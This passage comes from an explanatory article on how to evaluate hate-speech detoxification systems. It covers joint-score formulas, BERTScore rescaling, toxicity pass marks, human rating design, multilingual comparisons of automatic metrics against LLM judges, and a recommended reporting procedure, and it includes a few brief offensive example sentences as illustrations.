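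The judge's scores also need checking. Its joint score for French was 0.724 for the human rewrites and 0.889 for GemDetox's. The organisers had trained the judge on human ratings that included no French, so the higher score may not mean that GemDetox's rewrites were better.

### What to ask people

People can recognise hate that automatic methods miss, but the result depends on what they are asked. In the 2024 competition, raters saw the original and the rewrite in random order and chose the more offensive text, or neither. The rewrite scored 1 if they chose the original, 0.5 if they chose neither and 0 if they chose the rewrite. One sample pair consisted of "I am Nancy and I like to ruin people's fun" and an obscene version of the same sentence.

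A score of 1 therefore means only that the rewrite is less offensive than the original. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* gives a French example in which the system replaced a sexist insult with "idiots", and an Italian example in which the rewrite still ends by calling everybody "idiots". Both rewrites could score 1. "These people are pests" could too, if raters found it slightly milder than "these people are vermin". To find out whether the hate is gone, evaluators must also ask whether the rewrite, read by itself, still attacks or demeans anyone.

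Raters also disagree about what is harmful. Hartmann and colleagues note that annotators' backgrounds and beliefs affect which borderline texts they label toxic. They recommend defining toxicity with the communities affected and publishing the disagreement instead of averaging the labels. If one of three raters belongs to the group the sentence mentions and is the only one to find the rewrite demeaning, a majority vote will label it clean and discard the opinion of the rater who may know most about it.

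### Multiplying the three scores

Competitions need one number to rank systems. The usual joint score is the product of non-toxicity, similarity and fluency for each sentence, averaged over all n sentences:

J = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ (non-toxicityᵢ × similarityᵢ × fluencyᵢ)

Each of the three lies between 0 and 1. The examples in this table are invented.

| Rewrite | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Average | Product |
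|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited copy | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Sentence on another topic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Sound rewrite | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Half-cleaned rewrite | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Polite but hostile paraphrase | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Averaging the scores still gives the unedited copy 0.67, because its perfect similarity and fluency offset its toxicity. Multiplying them gives 0.02, because one score near zero brings the product close to zero.

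The order matters because multiplying the scores after averaging them can hide failures. Suppose a system copies one toxic sentence unchanged (non-toxicity 0, similarity 1) and replaces another with an unrelated clean one (non-toxicity 1, similarity 0), and both outputs are perfectly fluent. Non-toxicity and similarity each average 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25. Multiplying within each sentence first gives 0 for both, which is correct because both rewrites failed.

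Multiplying the scores still allows trade-offs between moderate ones. The half-cleaned rewrite beats the sound one because it stays closer to the original and reads better. The polite but hostile paraphrase wins because the classifier misses its hostility, and no formula for combining the scores can correct that error.

Raw BERTScore is also a poor similarity measure here because, with RoBERTa-large, unrelated sentences score about 0.83 rather than near zero. If the sentence on another topic had a raw BERTScore of 0.83 and the sound rewrite 0.95, their products would be 0.83 and 0.81, so the irrelevant sentence would score higher. Rescaling with the 0.831 baseline, and treating negative values as zero, changes the products to 0 and 0.60. An evaluator who uses BERTScore in a joint score therefore needs to rescale it.

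### A pass mark, then similarity

Another method is to reject every rewrite below a fixed non-toxicity score and rank the rest by similarity. With a threshold of 0.90, the unedited copy and the half-cleaned rewrite in the table both fail, however similar they are to the original. The polite but hostile paraphrase still ranks first, above the sound rewrite, which now ranks above the sentence on another topic.

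The 2024 competition's formal definition of detoxification similarly requires that the classifier label the output non-toxic and that similarity and fluency each reach a threshold. But the competition's automatic ranking used the product of the three scores.

A pass mark is useful only if unedited originals fail it. He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Prompt Once*, report how many ParaDetox texts scored above 0.7 and above 0.9 for toxicity on Perspective API. Their results include the unedited originals:

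| | Average toxicity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited originals | 0.775 | 77.8% | 13.4% | 1.000 |
| Human rewrites | 0.166 | 0% | 0% | 0.828 |

With a toxicity threshold of 0.9, about 87% of the unedited originals would pass. With a threshold of 0.7, about 22% still would. An evaluator needs a stricter threshold, and can choose one by finding the score that most human rewrites fall below and most originals exceed.

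How evaluators count failures also affects which system ranks higher. Suppose 50 of one system's 100 rewrites pass, with an average similarity of 0.95 among those 50, while 95 of another system's 100 pass, with an average of 0.85 among those 95. Ranking the systems by the similarity of their passing rewrites favours the first, even though half its rewrites failed. If each failure counts as zero, the averages are 0.48 and 0.81.

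When a system uses a classifier's pass mark to choose its output, generating more candidates makes it more likely that the classifier wrongly passes one. If it wrongly passes 5% of hateful candidates, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 hateful candidates gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Ranking by similarity may then select that candidate, as it can in HCDIR. The final evaluation therefore needs a different classifier from the one inside the system.

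### Testing the measures in nine languages

Protasov and colleagues tested how well the automatic measures agree with human ratings from the 2024 competition. The ratings cover the output of 20 systems on 100 toxic sentences in each of nine languages: Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. This gave 16,600 pairs of originals and rewrites.

Native speakers compared the toxicity of each pair and judged, yes or no, whether the two texts had a similar meaning. They also rated the fluency of each text separately. A rewrite scored 1 for fluency if it was at least as fluent as the original, and 0 otherwise.

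The old toxicity measure was simply the classifier's non-toxicity for the rewrite. The new one also uses the original and a human reference:

- If the rewrite's non-toxicity is lower than the original's, the score is 0.
- If it is at least as high as the human reference's, the score is 1.
- In between, the score is apparently the rewrite's own non-toxicity.

The new measure can cancel some of a classifier's bias. Suppose the original is "those clowns at the mosque cancelled the fair again", and the human reference says "the people at the mosque" instead. The classifier might give the reference a non-toxicity score of only 0.70 because it mentions a mosque. If the classifier gave an equally harmless rewrite 0.72, that rewrite would get 0.72 on the old measure and 1 on the new one.

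But the comparison misses any hate that the classifier does not detect. If the classifier gives a hostile paraphrase a non-toxicity of 0.98 and the human reference 0.97, the paraphrase scores 1 in the comparison.

With the same classifier, the new measure agreed better with human judgments than the old one in every language except English, where the old one was slightly better. The 2025 competition adopted the new approach. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* gives a different formula for the competition's measure. Under that formula, a rewrite with a non-toxicity of 0.02 could score 0.51, while a perfectly clean one could score 0.50. The formula is presumably a misprint, but it shows why researchers should publish their scoring code.

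Protasov and colleagues changed the other two parts of the joint score as well:

| | Old joint score | New joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | rewrite only | relative to the original and the human reference |
| Similarity | to the original | 0.4 × similarity to the original + 0.6 × similarity to the reference |
| Fluency | ChrF, which counts character sequences shared with the reference | XCOMET-lite, a translation metric that reads all three texts |

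The old joint score agreed least with people in all nine languages. One weakness was ChrF, which had almost no correlation with human fluency ratings in several languages. The new joint score did best in Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Russian. In the other four languages, a simpler product of XCOMET-lite and the new toxicity measure did best. That product still partly measures content, because XCOMET-lite also responds to changes in meaning.

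The results of this study support measuring toxicity separately and combining it with other scores. They do not show how a joint score with BERTScore would perform, because the study measured similarity as the cosine between LaBSE sentence vectors.

### Where LLM judges agree with people

Protasov and colleagues also asked six language models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of DeepSeek, the same kinds of questions that the human raters answered. This table shows where the automatic measures did better than all six models.

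| Quality | Automatic measure | Languages where it beat every prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | new classifier measure | Chinese |
| Content | weighted LaBSE similarity | Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi, Ukrainian |
| Fluency | XCOMET-lite | Amharic, Chinese |

For toxicity, LLM judges were therefore usually the better choice. GPT-4.1 mini did well in all nine languages, and a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters did best in Russian. Protasov and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, on human ratings. It agreed best with people on toxicity in Amharic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian. Evaluators can download this model and keep a fixed copy, which avoids the problem that ended Perspective API's usefulness.

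On a second Russian dataset, with the output of 15 systems from a 2022 competition, the new classifier measure beat both language models tested, although it had been far behind nearly all the language models on the first Russian dataset. An evaluator cannot assume that the better method for one dataset will be better for another, even in the same language.

LLM judges often measured fluency better than the alternatives, but still not well. In their report on the 2025 competition, Dementieva and colleagues found that every model they prompted had a correlation below 0.35 with human fluency ratings, and they decided not to use any of them for fluency. The human ratings were also very uneven. Only 984 of the 12,279 pairs set aside for training had a rewrite less fluent than its original, and models trained on these pairs learned to approve every rewrite.

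The toxicity ratings are also skewed towards success, though less strongly, so these correlations depend on a minority of failures. Those failures are also mostly of one kind, because the competition's data covers rude wording rather than hateful messages. For the French data added in 2025, the organisers prompted a language model to remove sentences that could not be detoxified without changing their content. It removed about half of the highly toxic sentences and 22% of the moderately toxic ones.

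The best measure of whether a system has removed hate could therefore be different, and evaluators need hateful test sentences to find out.

### A reporting procedure

An evaluation that claims to show that a system removes hate could follow these steps:

1. Separate the originals whose message is itself hateful from those that are only rudely worded. Report results for each group, including how many sentences the system refused to rewrite.
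2. Score the originals, the rewrites and the human references with the same version of a toxicity classifier or LLM judge that played no part in the system. Include an unedited copy as a baseline.
3. Test that classifier or judge on hateful sentences without offensive words and on harmless sentences that name the same groups. Report both error rates.
4. Ask people, including members of the groups concerned, whether each rewrite in a sample is less hateful than the original and whether it is still hateful. Report how far they disagree.
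5. Give the share of rewrites that pass a stated toxicity mark, then BERTScore precision, recall and F1 for those that pass. If a joint score is necessary, multiply the scores within each sentence and rescale BERTScore first.
6. Publish the scores for every sentence, with the model versions, dates, prompts, thresholds and code.
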